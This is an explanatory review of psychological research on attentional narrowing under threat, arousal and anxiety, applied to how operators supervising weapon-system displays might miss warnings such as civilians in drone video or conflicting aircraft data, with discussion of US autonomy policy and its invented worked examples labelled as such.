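# Attentional Narrowing Under Threat and the Monitoring of Weapon System Displays

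## Attention, threat and the operator's displays

Attentional narrowing is a reduction in the range of cues that a person takes in or uses. A cue is any information that could guide the task, such as a moving figure, an aircraft's altitude or a call on the radio. Psychologists have studied narrowing under threat mainly in laboratories and among eyewitnesses to crime, and police officers often describe something like it after a shooting. Many call it tunnel vision, a term that describes the feeling of seeing only the centre of a scene and is not a measurement.

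The same problem may arise for people who supervise weapons through screens. Armed forces keep a person at the screen partly to stop mistaken attacks. To do that, the operator has to notice signs of a mistake, such as a civilian walking into the edge of the video or an altitude that does not fit an aircraft marked hostile. If danger reduces the number of cues an operator uses, this safeguard is weakest during the heaviest fighting. But operators also miss warnings because of fatigue, a bad display or a colleague's silence, and an observer can have trouble telling these misses from ones caused by danger.

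### Selection and capacity

Attention involves both what a person attends to and how much attention they have to give. Kahneman (1973), in *Attention and Effort*, illustrated this with a schoolboy, who attends to the wrong thing if he reads a detective story while his teacher talks, and has less attention for anything if he is drowsy.

Selective attention, the first side, means that people let some of the available information control what they do, in preference to the rest. Kahneman borrowed the psychologist Anne Treisman's classification of attention tasks by what a person must select. This can be one source, such as a single voice channel; one type of target, such as pickup trucks; one attribute of an object, such as its altitude rather than its speed; or one kind of response. He reported growing agreement that different rules govern these varieties, so a laboratory result about following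 one of two loudspeakers may not hold for spotting a pedestrian in drone video.

The second side is capacity, which is limited. Some of the limits are clearly physical. The eye sees sharply in only a small area, so a weapon operator, like a student in an experiment, has to scan a scene piece by piece to see all of it. Psychologists have argued for much longer about whether the brain has a similar bottleneck.

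Donald Broadbent's filter theory placed the bottleneck in attention at or just before perception. When two messages arrive together, a person perceives one while the other waits briefly as an unanalysed echo or image. A rival model, associated with Deutsch and Deutsch, placed the bottleneck later, because people extract the meaning of everything at once but can start only one response at a time. If an operator receives two radio calls together, the second may never register as words under Broadbent's theory, whereas under the rival model the operator understands both and acts on one.

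Kahneman thought the evidence contradicted both the early and late bottleneck theories. Selecting one input affects how well people perceive the others, which conflicts with a late bottleneck, and people can divide attention between messages, which conflicts with an early one. He proposed treating attention as effort, a limited resource that people allocate flexibly. His example is a driver who chats easily in city traffic but stops talking to make a difficult turn. On this view, how well an operator can monitor a second display depends on how demanding the first one is at that moment.

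The theory gives no way to calculate how many displays an operator can safely watch. Psychologists had tried to express human capacity in bits per second, as engineers do for a telephone line, but Kahneman judged that the estimates varied too much across tasks and stages of practice to be useful.

Attention is goal-directed when it follows what a person is trying to do, and stimulus-driven when it goes to whatever stands out or looks dangerous, regardless of the person's aim. Kahneman used the older terms voluntary and involuntary attention, and drew on Daniel Berlyne's finding that novel, complex and incongruous stimuli are more arousing and more likely to capture behaviour. An operator who studies a suspect vehicle because that is the job is using goal-directed attention, while a flash on the screen draws stimulus-driven attention. A person walking into the corner of the picture may attract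 neither, because that person is not part of the search and does not stand out.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible and unexpected because attention is on something else. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published the best-known demonstration in 1999. Their viewers counted passes between basketball players on a video, and roughly half failed to report a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the game. Nobody had frightened these viewers, so an operator's failure to notice a pedestrian during an attack is not by itself evidence that fear caused it. Attentional tunneling, which means staying on one display, cue or task for longer than is safe while neglecting others, is not by itself evidence of fear either, because an absorbing task is enough to produce it.

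### Arousal, threat, anxiety, workload and time pressure

Everyday talk of "stress" runs together several conditions that need separate names.

Arousal is bodily and mental activation, which shows in heart rate, skin conductance or pupil size. It can rise without fear, as it does after a loud noise. Threat is a situation that a person judges likely to harm them or others they must protect. An operator far from the fighting can therefore be under threat if a patrol that depends on them is in danger. State anxiety is the worry or fear a person feels at the moment, rather than a lasting tendency to be anxious. It often accompanies threat, though an experienced operator may judge a situation dangerous and feel little anxiety.

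Workload is the demand a task makes on limited capacity, and time pressure is a shortage of time to meet that demand. Workload and threat can vary independently, since a busy training exercise can involve heavy workload without any threat, while one slow vehicle approaching a friendly patrol may pose a grave threat and leave very little to do.

These conditions can be defined separately but are hard to tell apart from physical signs. Kahneman argued that mental effort produces some of the same signs as other arousal, including a wider pupil, and that those signs track effort second by second. He distinguished effort from other arousal by its cause. Effort corresponds to what people are doing, while the arousal from a drug or a loud noise corresponds to what is happening to them. An operator's wide pupil could therefore indicate either fear or the effort of a difficult calculation.

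The same problem arises in experiments when researchers frighten and hurry people at the same time, because they cannot tell which of the two impaired performance. The difference is important for the theory that arousal itself reduces the range of cues people use. If that theory is right, noise should narrow attention much as fear does.

### What a supervising operator watches

The most familiar display is sensor video, from a drone or a fixed camera. Zooming in shows the operator more detail but removes the surroundings, so the zoom level determines which cues are available. Beside the video there may be a track display, a map on which each symbol represents a track. A track is the system's continuing record of one detected object, with its position, speed, altitude and identity label. Software or another person infers the label, and it can be wrong even when the measurements are right.

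Software may also suggest targets by comparing sensor data with a stored profile and marking any match with a box, arrow or similar symbol. This marking, called target cueing, helps the operator but can make them miss cues elsewhere on the screen. Alerts compete with the rest of the display for the operator's visual attention, and the operator also hears reports from troops, other crews and commanders over voice channels.

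Ukraine's Delta software combines many functions and data sources in one system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, lists among its features live video with AI analysis, friend-or-foe identification, secure messaging, and tools that keep drones out of each other's way. Delta's inputs range from commercial satellites and acoustic sensors to reports that civilians submit through chatbots. CSIS also describes the crew behind a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a first-person-view drone. A pilot flies, someone else watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to engage. The commander is therefore often not the person best placed to see a warning.

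The CSIS paper also claims that human operators cannot process the volume and tempo of data that future unmanned warfare will bring, and therefore argues for putting AI at the core of the system. It offers no measurements of operators to support this claim. The claim fits what psychologists say about limited capacity, but it does not specify which cues operators would miss first.

### Approving an attack and failing to stop one

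In what military writers call human-in-the-loop systems, the software nominates a target, but a person must approve the engagement. In human-on-the-loop systems, the software can select and engage targets by itself while a person watches and may stop it. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautions that these are not universally agreed legal categories, and that the real degree of control depends on the system's design, how a force deploys it, and whether an operator can intervene before the engagement.

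The article also describes a strike that fits neither arrangement. A Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone towards the station, and its software then selected the specific object to hit.

Approval and veto differ mainly in what happens when the operator does nothing. If a distracted, overloaded or unsure operator fails to act, the weapon stays idle under approval but goes ahead with the attack under supervision. A veto therefore depends on the operator noticing a reason to use it in time. Approval offers less protection than it seems to, because an operator who expects to approve and looks only for grounds to refuse also depends on noticing those grounds, and will approve the attack if none turn up.

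The governing United States policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including those on remotely operated platforms. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can halt an engagement. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), people routinely conflate the two terms. This confusion is serious for the study of missed warnings because, when an operator's attention lapses, a semi-autonomous weapon by default does not engage a new target, while an operator-supervised one does.

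The directive sets three brief requirements for operator interfaces. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and it must give them feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. These requirements are sensible, but a console could meet all of them while its operators missed most of the civilians who came into view. The directive sets no minimum for how many warnings a trained operator must catch and no time limit for catching them.

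That text may change. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. On 13 August, the official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, published by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), still showed the January 2023 version with no amendment. No revised text was publicly known by early October, though one may exist.

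CSIS wants the update to treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. If the department agreed, the interface requirements would presumably apply to the consoles that run such software as well as those that control a particular drone or missile.

### One console and four ways to miss a warning

In a hypothetical case that illustrates these distinctions, an operator sits in a cabin, out of danger, watching drone video of a road. Software has flagged a vehicle as a possible target and drawn a box around it. The operator is looking at the vehicle when a friendly patrol near the road reports over the headset that it is under attack.

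A person on foot also enters at the lower left edge of the video frame. Meanwhile, on the track display to the right, the system has labelled a second track, an aircraft, as hostile. The figures beside the label show it flying level at 34,000 feet, and its transponder has answered an electronic query with a civilian code. This doesn't prove the aircraft harmless, since a hostile crew could send a civilian code, but it conflicts with the label, and an attentive operator would want the conflict resolved before anyone fired.

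The person is a peripheral cue only because the figure is far from where the viewer is looking. The altitude is also peripheral until the operator turns to the second display. Even then it may remain a low-priority cue, which is a cue in any location that ranks low for the viewer at that moment because it is faint or seems irrelevant. A bright red "hostile" label, for example, can draw attention away from a small grey number directly beside it.

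If the vehicle exploded and the person died, or a missile hit an airliner, investigators would find that there had been a warning that nobody used. At least four different failures could explain this.

| Failure | The person at the frame edge | The second track |
|---|---|---|
| Not displayed | The operator had zoomed in, and the figure was outside the picture | The altitude was in a menu that nobody had opened |
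| Not noticed | The figure was on the screen, and the operator never registered it | The number was visible, and the operator took in only the label |
| Misread | The operator saw the figure and took it for a fighter | The operator read the altitude and matched it to the wrong aircraft |
| Not passed on | A crew member recognised a civilian and did not tell the commander in time | A second operator doubted the label and spoke on a channel that nobody was monitoring |

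Attentional narrowing can explain the second row. It may contribute to the third if a frightened operator uses too few cues to interpret what they have seen, but an ambiguous picture or a firm expectation could cause the same error. It cannot explain why an operator did not know an altitude that the console never showed. An operator who sees the civilian, understands, and lets the attack proceed has not missed anything, so that case is a matter of law and ethics.

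The four stages form a chain, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly a chain weakens. Let *d* be the probability that the console displays a warning, *n* the probability that the operator notices a displayed warning, *r* the probability of reading a noticed one correctly, and *p* the probability that a correct reading reaches someone who can halt the attack in time. The warning then stops the attack with probability

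*d* × *n* × *r* × *p*.

If each stage works 90% of the time, the whole chain works about 66% of the time. Perfect noticing would raise that to about 73%. These figures are made up, and a second person watching the same video would add another chain and improve the odds. The example still shows why the cause of a miss matters for preventing another, because training in calm and careful scanning will not help when *d* is zero.

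## Arousal and the range of cues people use

The best-known explanation of attentional narrowing is Easterbrook's (1959) proposal, in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, that people use fewer cues as their arousal rises. He reviewed earlier work on animals and people, and hoped this one principle would explain why emotion helps performance in some studies and harms it in others.

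Easterbrook called the cues that people drop "peripheral", meaning that they were low in priority and only "occasionally or partially relevant". Researchers disagree about a separate question, whether a cue's position also affects how likely people are to drop it.

### How fewer cues produce an inverted U

In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to tell a brighter stimulus from a darker one, and gave them electric shocks for mistakes. Stronger shocks sped up learning to a point and then slowed it down. When the two brightnesses were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with a weaker shock. Psychologists later generalised this into the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that performance follows an inverted U as arousal increases, peaking at lower arousal for complex tasks than for simple ones.

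Kahneman called the original study a crude experiment with a few dozen mice, but thought its conclusions held in a very wide range of situations. The law also explained odd results. For example, loud noise and lack of sleep each harm performance on a complex reaction task, yet people who suffer both do better than people who only lack sleep, presumably because the noise wakes them up. A notice from the University of Amsterdam (2024) described the evidence for the law as mixed, but *Adaptive arousal regulation* (PNAS, 2025) cites recent pupil measurements in humans and mice as confirmation that performance usually peaks at moderate arousal.

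Easterbrook's hypothesis gives a reason for the curve. At low arousal, people take in many cues, including irrelevant ones that distract them. As arousal rises, they drop the irrelevant cues and perform better. If arousal keeps rising, they run out of irrelevant cues and start to lose relevant ones, so performance falls. A complex task needs more cues than a simple one, so performance on it starts to fall at a lower level of arousal.

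Suppose the operator who is watching the vehicle and the second track has six cues available. In order of priority, they are:

1. the vehicle's position in the video;
2. the vehicle's direction of movement;
3. the "hostile" label on the aircraft;
4. the aircraft's altitude;
5. the person at the edge of the frame;
6. the drone's battery level.

The operator needs only the first two cues to keep the camera on the vehicle. Deciding whether to stop either attack requires the first five, because the operator has to check the label against the altitude and work out how close the person is to the vehicle.

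Let *R* be the number of cues the operator is using and *m* the number the task needs. Assume that the operator always drops the lowest-priority cue first, and that each irrelevant cue still in use costs a tenth of full performance through distraction. Performance is then

*R* / *m* if *R* is no greater than *m*, and 1 − 0.1 × (*R* − *m*) if *R* is greater than *m*.

| Cues in use, as arousal rises | Keeping the camera on the vehicle (needs 2) | Deciding whether to stop an attack (needs 5) |
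|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |

Both columns rise and then fall, and the more complex task peaks first. When the range drops from six cues to three, the operator gets better at following the vehicle but worse at judging whether to attack it. An instructor who saw only the steady camera work might think the operator was coping well.

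The scores are invented, and they understate the danger. An operator using three cues still has 60% of what the decision requires, but the missing cues, the altitude and the person, are the only two reasons to stop.

The example also shows a weakness in the hypothesis, which has no rule for converting a heart rate or pupil size into a number of cues. A researcher who sees only that performance rose or fell can therefore always pick a range of cues that fits the result. A proper test has to measure which cues people use.

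### Money, heat, drugs and danger

In most early tests, people did two tasks at once. The main task was typically to follow a moving target, and the secondary task was to respond to occasional signals elsewhere. If arousal narrows attention, aroused people should get worse at the secondary task but stay as good at the main one, or even improve.

In 1952, Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin raised arousal by increasing the pay for two tasks, tracking a target and responding to signals at the edge of vision. People tracked the target better but did worse on the signals. The experiment involved no threat, and participants may have decided to put more effort into the task they thought was more important, in which case they narrowed their attention by choice.

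In 1958, Bursill had people work in extreme heat and humidity, and the balance again shifted from signals at the edge towards the central task. When he told people that the signals at the edge were important, the shift disappeared. Evidently they could still see those signals in the heat but had been giving them less attention.

Other researchers changed arousal with drugs, noise and sleep deprivation. Callaway concluded that amphetamine, a stimulant, reduced people's use of peripheral cues, while atropine, which Kahneman describes as lowering arousal, increased it. Hockey found that loud noise strengthened people's preference for central targets and that sleep deprivation weakened it. These manipulations have little in common with one another or with fear, which is good evidence that narrowing has a general cause.

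Orehek (2009), in *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link Between Arousal and Focus*, classifies Bacon's 1974 study as one that used psychological threat. Bacon concluded that arousal makes people less responsive to whatever had attracted less of their attention to begin with. He measured responses to secondary signals that people heard as well as ones they saw, so the effect was not confined to vision. An operator might, for example, become less responsive to a quiet radio call.

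In a 1971 study, Weltman, Smith and Egstrom put people in a pressure chamber and led them to believe they were experiencing the conditions of a 60-foot dive, although the pressure never changed. The participants did as well as a comparison group on a central visual task but detected fewer lights at the edge of their vision. Their heart rates and anxiety also rose.

The fake dive is the closest of these studies to the situation of a threatened operator, because people believed they were in danger and their performance on the main task showed no sign of trouble. However, the divers feared for themselves, while a weapon operator in a cabin usually fears for somebody else. The study also cannot separate the effects of arousal from those of anxiety, because the chamber raised both.

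Cornsweet, however, found that people used a peripheral cue more effectively when the central signal it predicted was associated with an electric shock. People under threat evidently still attend to the edge of a scene if it contains information about the threat. An operator who fears an attack on a patrol may spot a second gunman at the corner of the video more quickly than a child there.

### Drowsiness, distraction and faint cues

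Kahneman accepted that high arousal narrows attention, but he did not think this could explain the whole inverted U. If drowsy people perform badly because they use too many cues, drowsiness must be a state of excessive openness to the world, which he found unlikely. He thought it more plausible that drowsy people never properly take up the task or don't notice that they are doing it badly. An operator at the end of a night shift may therefore miss the person on the road even though the operator's attention has not narrowed.

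He also pointed out that very aroused people are easily distracted, whereas Easterbrook's hypothesis implies that they should concentrate best. Wachtel had suggested a possible explanation in 1967. If attention is like a beam of light, its width and steadiness can vary separately, so a frightened person could have a narrow beam that jumps about. An operator in that state might look at every part of the screen within a few seconds and still fail to connect an altitude with a label. The evidence for the jumping was weaker than for the narrowing, and came largely from clinical observation.

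The assumption that people drop irrelevant cues first is also doubtful, because they must already have recognised those cues as irrelevant. Donald Broadbent briefly showed people pairs of words, one in heavy print and one much fainter. Loud noise slightly helped them to read the heavy word, but made them worse at reading the faint word when asked for it. In another of his experiments, people saw a mixture of red and white digits. Noise made them worse at reporting the digits of one colour, but slightly better when they could report digits of any colour.

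Broadbent's heavy and faint words resemble the red "hostile" label and the small grey altitude beside it. In the worked example, the altitude ranked fourth because it was less important to the operator. Broadbent's results suggest that an aroused operator could miss the altitude even after deciding it was the most important number on the screen, because the label is easier to see. Kahneman concluded that high arousal makes the allocation of attention more uneven and less precise.

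Two smaller studies found less narrowing than Easterbrook's hypothesis predicts. In *Interaction of Arousal and Task Difficulty upon Perceptual Restriction*, people did a central task while estimating how many black dots, from one to eight, surrounded it. Half of them kept a hand in ice water, which made them worse at estimating the dots when the central task was fairly easy but better when it was extremely difficult. Arousal alone evidently does not determine the range of cues people use, since the difficulty of the central task can reverse its effect.

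*Easterbrook's hypothesis and eyewitness cue utilization* (Hill, 1983) used exercise to raise arousal. College students either rested or worked on an ergometer for nine minutes, at 50, 65 or 85% of their maximum heart rate, and then watched 24 slides of a wallet-snatching. The harder exercise had no significant effect on their memory for central or peripheral details. This is some evidence that a fast heart rate alone does not narrow attention. But the study was a master's thesis, it tested memory rather than attention directly, and the students saw the slides after exercising, when their heart rates may already have been falling.

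### Does arousal or threat do the narrowing?

Van Steenbergen, Band and Hommel (2011), in *Threat but not arousal narrows attention*, tried to separate the effects of threat and arousal. They showed people negative, positive or neutral pictures and measured pupil size as an index of arousal. After each picture, people had to look either towards a target or in the opposite direction. Looking away is harder because the eyes tend to go to a target automatically. The researchers used the difference in reaction time between the two instructions as an index of how selective attention was.

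Pupils widened after both negative and positive pictures, but attention became more selective only after negative ones. If arousal alone made attention more selective, the positive pictures should have done so too. The researchers concluded that attention can narrow independently of how much arousal rises.

This result is a serious problem for the claim that arousal alone narrows the range of cues people use, but the experiment measured something slightly different from what Easterbrook described. Resisting a glance at a target tests control over eye movements, not how many cues a person would combine in a decision. The threat was also only an unpleasant photograph, which can upset people even when they know it cannot hurt them.

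Sørensen and Barratt (2014) replied in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?* that arousal can narrow attention without any emotion. In their laboratory's experiments, a cue changed people's expectations about when a display would appear. In the condition the researchers took to be more arousing, people gave more attentional weight to the targets and separated them better from distractors. They also tended to hold fewer items in visual short-term memory.

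Attentional weight comes from Claus Bundesen's Theory of Visual Attention, in which the processing an object receives depends on its weight divided by the total weight of everything in view. If the vehicle has a weight of 3 and three other objects have a weight of 1 each, the vehicle gets 3/6, or half, and each of the others gets about 17%. If danger triples the vehicle's weight to 9, its share rises to 9/12, or 75%, and the share of each other object, including the person at the edge of the frame, halves to about 8% even though those objects haven't changed.

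Sørensen and Barratt proposed that general activation of the brain's cortex narrows attention by itself, and that the amygdala, which helps judge threats, may also send a signal that adds weight to whatever looks dangerous. This would explain why the negative pictures had an effect that the positive ones did not.

Sørensen and Barratt's evidence for the first process is weaker than it looks. They hypothesised that expectation changed cortical arousal, but knowing when a display will appear could help people select targets for other reasons. They also explain the inverted U differently from Easterbrook, who thought that over-aroused people fail because they lose relevant cues. Sørensen and Barratt suggest that once the targets are as salient as they can be, more arousal can only strengthen the distractors, so irrelevant cues come back in. An operator could miss the altitude either way, but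 removing clutter from the screen would help much more if Sørensen and Barratt are right.

Whether arousal alone narrows attention or threat is also needed affects which situations should concern weapon operators. If arousal is enough, noise, heat or coffee could narrow an operator's attention even when there is no threat. If threat is necessary, narrowing would occur mainly in combat, and a noisy training exercise would not reproduce it. The early work with heat, drugs and noise makes it unlikely that threat is always necessary. It seems more likely that threat adds to the effect of arousal.

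### What the person is trying to do

In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, Orehek argued instead that arousal is a signal of urgency, which makes people do more of whatever they are already doing. Someone trying to settle a question quickly will narrow their attention as arousal rises, while someone comparing alternatives will broaden it.

He tested this in eight studies. Four concerned the need for closure, which is the desire for a firm answer, whatever it is. More arousal went with narrower attention when people had a high need for closure and with broader attention when they had a low need. The other four compared a mindset of getting moving, which he called locomotion, with one of evaluating options, which he called assessment. More arousal went with narrower attention in the locomotion mindset and broader attention in the assessment mindset.

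Orehek also had a good explanation for why earlier researchers nearly always found narrowing. Their experiments made one task explicitly more important than the other, so people had a reason to focus on it before their arousal increased.

This qualification may be less reassuring at a weapon console than elsewhere. An operator usually has one task that matters more than the rest, and often has too little time, which can itself increase the need for closure. Orehek would expect arousal to narrow attention under these conditions. But his results raise the possibility that an operator whose job is to look for reasons to stop an attack would respond to danger differently from one whose job is to complete it. Orehek's studies did not involve weapon displays, so this is a guess, though a military laboratory could test it fairly cheaply.

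### When fewer cues are enough

A narrower range of cues is not necessarily a bad thing. Hanoch and Vitouch (2004), in *When less is more*, rejected the assumption that more information is always better. They also argued that the usual inverted U relating arousal to performance is far too simple, and that arousal is not a single dimension. Kahneman had already described evidence that it is not. When people look at interesting pictures, their pupils widen, which suggests higher arousal, but their hearts slow down, which suggests lower arousal.

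Hanoch and Vitouch's argument applies to an operator who only has to keep a camera on a vehicle. It could also apply to an experienced operator who knows which two or three cues separate an airliner from an attacking aircraft and ignores the rest. But narrowing helps only if the operator keeps the right cues. Szymon Wichary, Jörg Rieskamp and a colleague found that people under emotional stress search for less information before they decide. According to a University of Basel notice about their paper, it is an open question when this shorter search can still lead to good decisions.

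Civilians at the edge of the frame are a hard case for this argument. They may be absent from most of the attacks an operator sees, so an operator who stops checking for them will usually miss nothing and may learn that the habit is efficient. The habit can be adaptive on average and still fail in the rare case when civilians are present, which is the case the armed forces put a person at the screen to catch.

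Even when attention narrows, it is hard to know what it will narrow to. In *Myths of trauma memory*, Davis, Hogan and Hart (2024) made this criticism of some expert witnesses in sexual assault trials, who claim that victims accurately remember the central details of an attack because stress focused their attention on them. They accept that there is considerable support for a link between emotion and narrowing, but argue that nobody can assume which details were central. Survivors have reported remembering the wallpaper, for example. People may attend to whatever serves their goals at that moment, and disgust or shame can turn their attention away from the thing that provoked it.

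Davis and colleagues also mention that a horrific sight can attract attention and cause emotion at the same time, in which case the emotion did not narrow the person's attention. An explosion on the video feed could have this effect on an operator. Attending to something also does not guarantee an accurate memory of it, because people store their interpretation along with what they saw. An operator who stared at a man carrying a pipe may sincerely remember a rifle. The paper concerns memory and courtrooms, so it does not estimate how often operators miss or misread a live display. But it is a good reason to distrust any investigator who infers what an operator saw from how frightened the operator was.

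The evidence supports a narrower version of Easterbrook's hypothesis. Arousal often leads people with a dominant task to make less use of low-priority cues, and their performance on that task can stay the same or improve. The evidence does not support the stronger claims that arousal always has this effect, that people stop using irrelevant cues before relevant ones, or that the number of cues explains the whole inverted U. Easterbrook's account also does little to explain worry, which itself takes up attention. Attentional control theory, a later account of anxiety, is based on the balance between goal-directed and stimulus-driven attention rather than the number of cues.

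## Anxiety and the loss of goal-directed attention

*Anxiety and Cognitive Performance* (Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues, 2007) sets out attentional control theory, which holds that anxiety weakens goal-directed attention and strengthens stimulus-driven attention. If the theory is right, an anxious operator finds it harder to keep looking for what the task requires and looks more often at whatever flashes, moves or seems dangerous.

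### From worry to distraction

The theory assumes that people become anxious when something threatens a current goal. They then try to find the source of the threat and decide what to do about it, which takes attention away from the task. For example, when the operator in the cabin hears that the patrol is under attack, he or she may start to think about what will happen to the soldiers or who will be blamed. These thoughts occupy working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. The operator needs the same store to compare the aircraft's altitude with its label.

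Michael Eysenck and Manuel Calvo had already described this effect of worry in 1992. The 2007 theory added the two attention systems, which affect each other. When goal-directed attention weakens, the operator is less able to resist glancing at a flashing icon, and an icon that looks dangerous also pulls attention away from the goal.

Eysenck and colleagues also assume that anxiety weakens control over attention even when nothing threatening is in view. Someone in danger who concentrates on a single spot may miss an attack from elsewhere, so it is safer to spread attention widely, which is nearly the opposite of tunnel vision.

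The theory makes an exception for tasks that involve threatening things, as a weapon operator's tasks often do. Anxiety might help an operator find an armed man. In one experiment that Eysenck and colleagues review, very anxious people were faster than others at finding an angry face in a neutral crowd. But they took longer to find a happy face when the surrounding faces were angry rather than neutral. Finding a happy face among angry ones is perhaps closer to noticing a civilian among fighters.

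### Inhibition, shifting and updating

"Goal-directed attention" is too broad to test directly, so the theory divides mental control into three functions described by the psychologist Akira Miyake and his colleagues.

- Inhibition is holding back an automatic response or resisting a distraction. An operator uses it to ignore a flashing battery icon while checking a track.
- Shifting is moving attention between tasks as the situation requires, such as from the drone video to the track display.
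- Updating is replacing old information in working memory with new information, such as an aircraft's latest altitude.

Eysenck and colleagues predict that anxiety impairs inhibition and shifting, because both control attention. They expect it to impair updating only under stressful conditions, when total demand on working memory rises. Results on that point were inconsistent. The review *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* treats inhibition and shifting as particularly relevant to military work.

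Some evidence on shifting comes from tests of whether people remember to do something later. In a 1994 study, Cockburn and Smith told people to ask a certain question when they heard a timer, and very anxious people forgot more often. An operator who plans to recheck an altitude after dealing with the vehicle could forget in the same way. The theory implies that a more conspicuous reminder would help, because the operator would have less need to keep the plan in mind.

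### The same result for more effort

Effectiveness is the quality of the result, which experimenters usually measure as accuracy, and efficiency is that quality relative to the effort or time spent. The theory predicts that anxiety harms efficiency more than effectiveness, because anxious people notice that they are struggling and try harder.

Suppose a calm operator and an anxious one each check 20 tracks and identify 18 correctly, but the calm operator takes 40 seconds per track and the anxious one takes 60. Both are 90% effective, but the calm operator is more efficient, making 1.35 correct identifications a minute compared with 0.9. This difference matters more in combat than in a laboratory, because a track may allow only 50 seconds for a decision. The anxious operator would then run out of time and become less effective as well.

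Extra effort can also hide the problem from a supervisor. Eysenck and Payne asked people to transform letters in their heads while responding quickly to occasional signals. Anxiety did not affect how well people did the letter task. But when participants were told they were being evaluated, the anxious ones responded more slowly to the signals, apparently because they had less capacity to spare. In a brain-imaging study, people with high state anxiety switched between tasks as well as others did but showed more activity in a region involved in switching.

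The evidence that anxious people try harder is mixed. They report more effort, and offers of money improve their performance less than other people's, presumably because they are already trying hard. But heart and circulation measures usually show no extra effort during the task.

People who are prone to anxiety tend to rate their control over attention as poorer. Derryberry and Reed found a correlation of −0.42 between the two measures, which means they share about 18% of their variance. This is a fairly strong correlation for a questionnaire study, but people have limited insight into their own attention.

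Shi, Sharpe and Abbott combined 58 studies of children and adults in a 2019 meta-analysis. According to *Relationships between Anxiety, Attention, and Reading Comprehension in Children*, their results largely supported the theory, and the effect of anxiety appeared to be larger in tasks with a high cognitive load. *Context-specific allocation of attentional control in anxiety and uncontrollability* adds that anxiety impaired efficiency, mainly in inhibition and switching, but not effectiveness. Research of this kind usually measures trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to be anxious, so it is better evidence of which operators might struggle than of what an attack does to a normally calm operator.

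### The threat of an electric shock

To study anxiety in people who are normally calm, experimenters often use the threat of shock. They attach electrodes to a volunteer and explain that a shock may come at any time, whatever the volunteer does. The volunteer then does a task during alternating periods of threat and safety. Robinson, Vytal and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, point out that each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in personality cannot explain the result.

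The procedure resembles the situation of an operator under threat more closely than a personality questionnaire does, but the volunteers, like the people in the fake dive, fear for themselves. They also cannot prevent the shock, whereas an operator may be able to protect a patrol by attacking.

The antisaccade task, a common test of inhibition, requires people to look away from an object that suddenly appears. *Anxiety, Inhibition, Efficiency, and Effectiveness* reports two experiments that compared more and less anxious people, without using shocks. The anxious group took longer to make a correct antisaccade, especially when the object was threatening, but made no more errors. The groups did equally well when they only had to look towards the object. The theory predicts this pattern for efficiency.

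Threat of shock also made people worse at looking away from the object and better at looking towards it, according to Stanković, Allenmark and Shi (2024) in *High task demand in dual-target paradigm redirects experimentally increased anxiety*. Together, these effects are good evidence for a shift from goal-directed to stimulus-driven attention. But they conflict with van Steenbergen and colleagues' finding that unpleasant pictures made attention more selective in a similar task, perhaps because pictures and the threat of shock affect attention differently.

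Findings from the Stroop task are even less consistent. People name the ink colour of a word, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. The delay measures how much the word distracts them. Robinson and colleagues found that patients with anxiety disorders and people with high trait anxiety generally showed more interference than others, although the patients' results on the Stroop task itself were mixed. Threat of shock tended to reduce interference, contrary to what one would expect from attentional control theory.

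Two experiments from the same laboratory had opposite results. Choi and colleagues asked people to classify pictures of buildings while ignoring words printed over them, and threat of shock worsened their performance when the word contradicted the picture. Hu and colleagues used the classic Stroop task and found that threat reduced interference. Robinson and colleagues suggest that Choi's task was too easy to occupy people fully, which left attention free for the distracting words. In the safe condition, people took about 740 milliseconds and made errors 3.1% of the time on Choi's task, compared with 960 milliseconds and 14% on Hu's.

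Hu's result warrants some caution because people also responded more slowly on the easy trials under threat. A Stroop score is the difference in response time between hard and easy trials, so it can shrink even if no one gets faster on the hard ones.

In another experiment, people had to press a key for every item except a rare one. Threat of shock reduced mistaken presses without slowing responses. This is encouraging, since an operator also has to hold back in rare cases. But the volunteers knew which item meant "stop", whereas an operator has to work that out from an altitude or a blurred figure.

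Danger also probably does not always draw attention towards threatening things. Robinson and colleagues describe a study in which people under threat of shock were slower to respond to a dot that appeared where a threatening item had just been, which suggests they had turned their attention away from it. Researchers found similar avoidance in people exposed to rocket attacks and people in simulated combat. Attentional control theory does not readily explain this. Anxious people might avoid a threat when looking at it does not help them act, but a weapon operator has a strong reason to keep looking.

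### What captures attention under threat

Kim and Anderson (2019), in *Threat Reduces Value-Driven but Not Salience-Driven Attentional Capture*, tested whether threat makes people more distractible in general. They first paid people to look at circles of particular colours, usually 10 cents for one colour and 2 cents for another. People then had to find the odd shape in a display, such as a diamond among circles, and colour no longer mattered. On half the trials, one of the wrong shapes had the colour that had usually earned 10 cents. Kim and Anderson recorded how often people looked at that shape first.

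In the first experiment, 35 people alternated between threat and safety every 20 trials, and the old reward colour distracted them equally in both conditions. Kim and Anderson suspected that anxiety was lasting into the safe periods, so they tested 30 new people without any shocks. The reward colour drew this second group's eyes significantly more (p = 0.017). A third experiment, with 28 people, separated threat and safety into longer periods. The reward colour delayed people less under threat (p = 0.047), but where they looked first did not change significantly. Threat therefore reduced distraction, but not consistently on the same measure.

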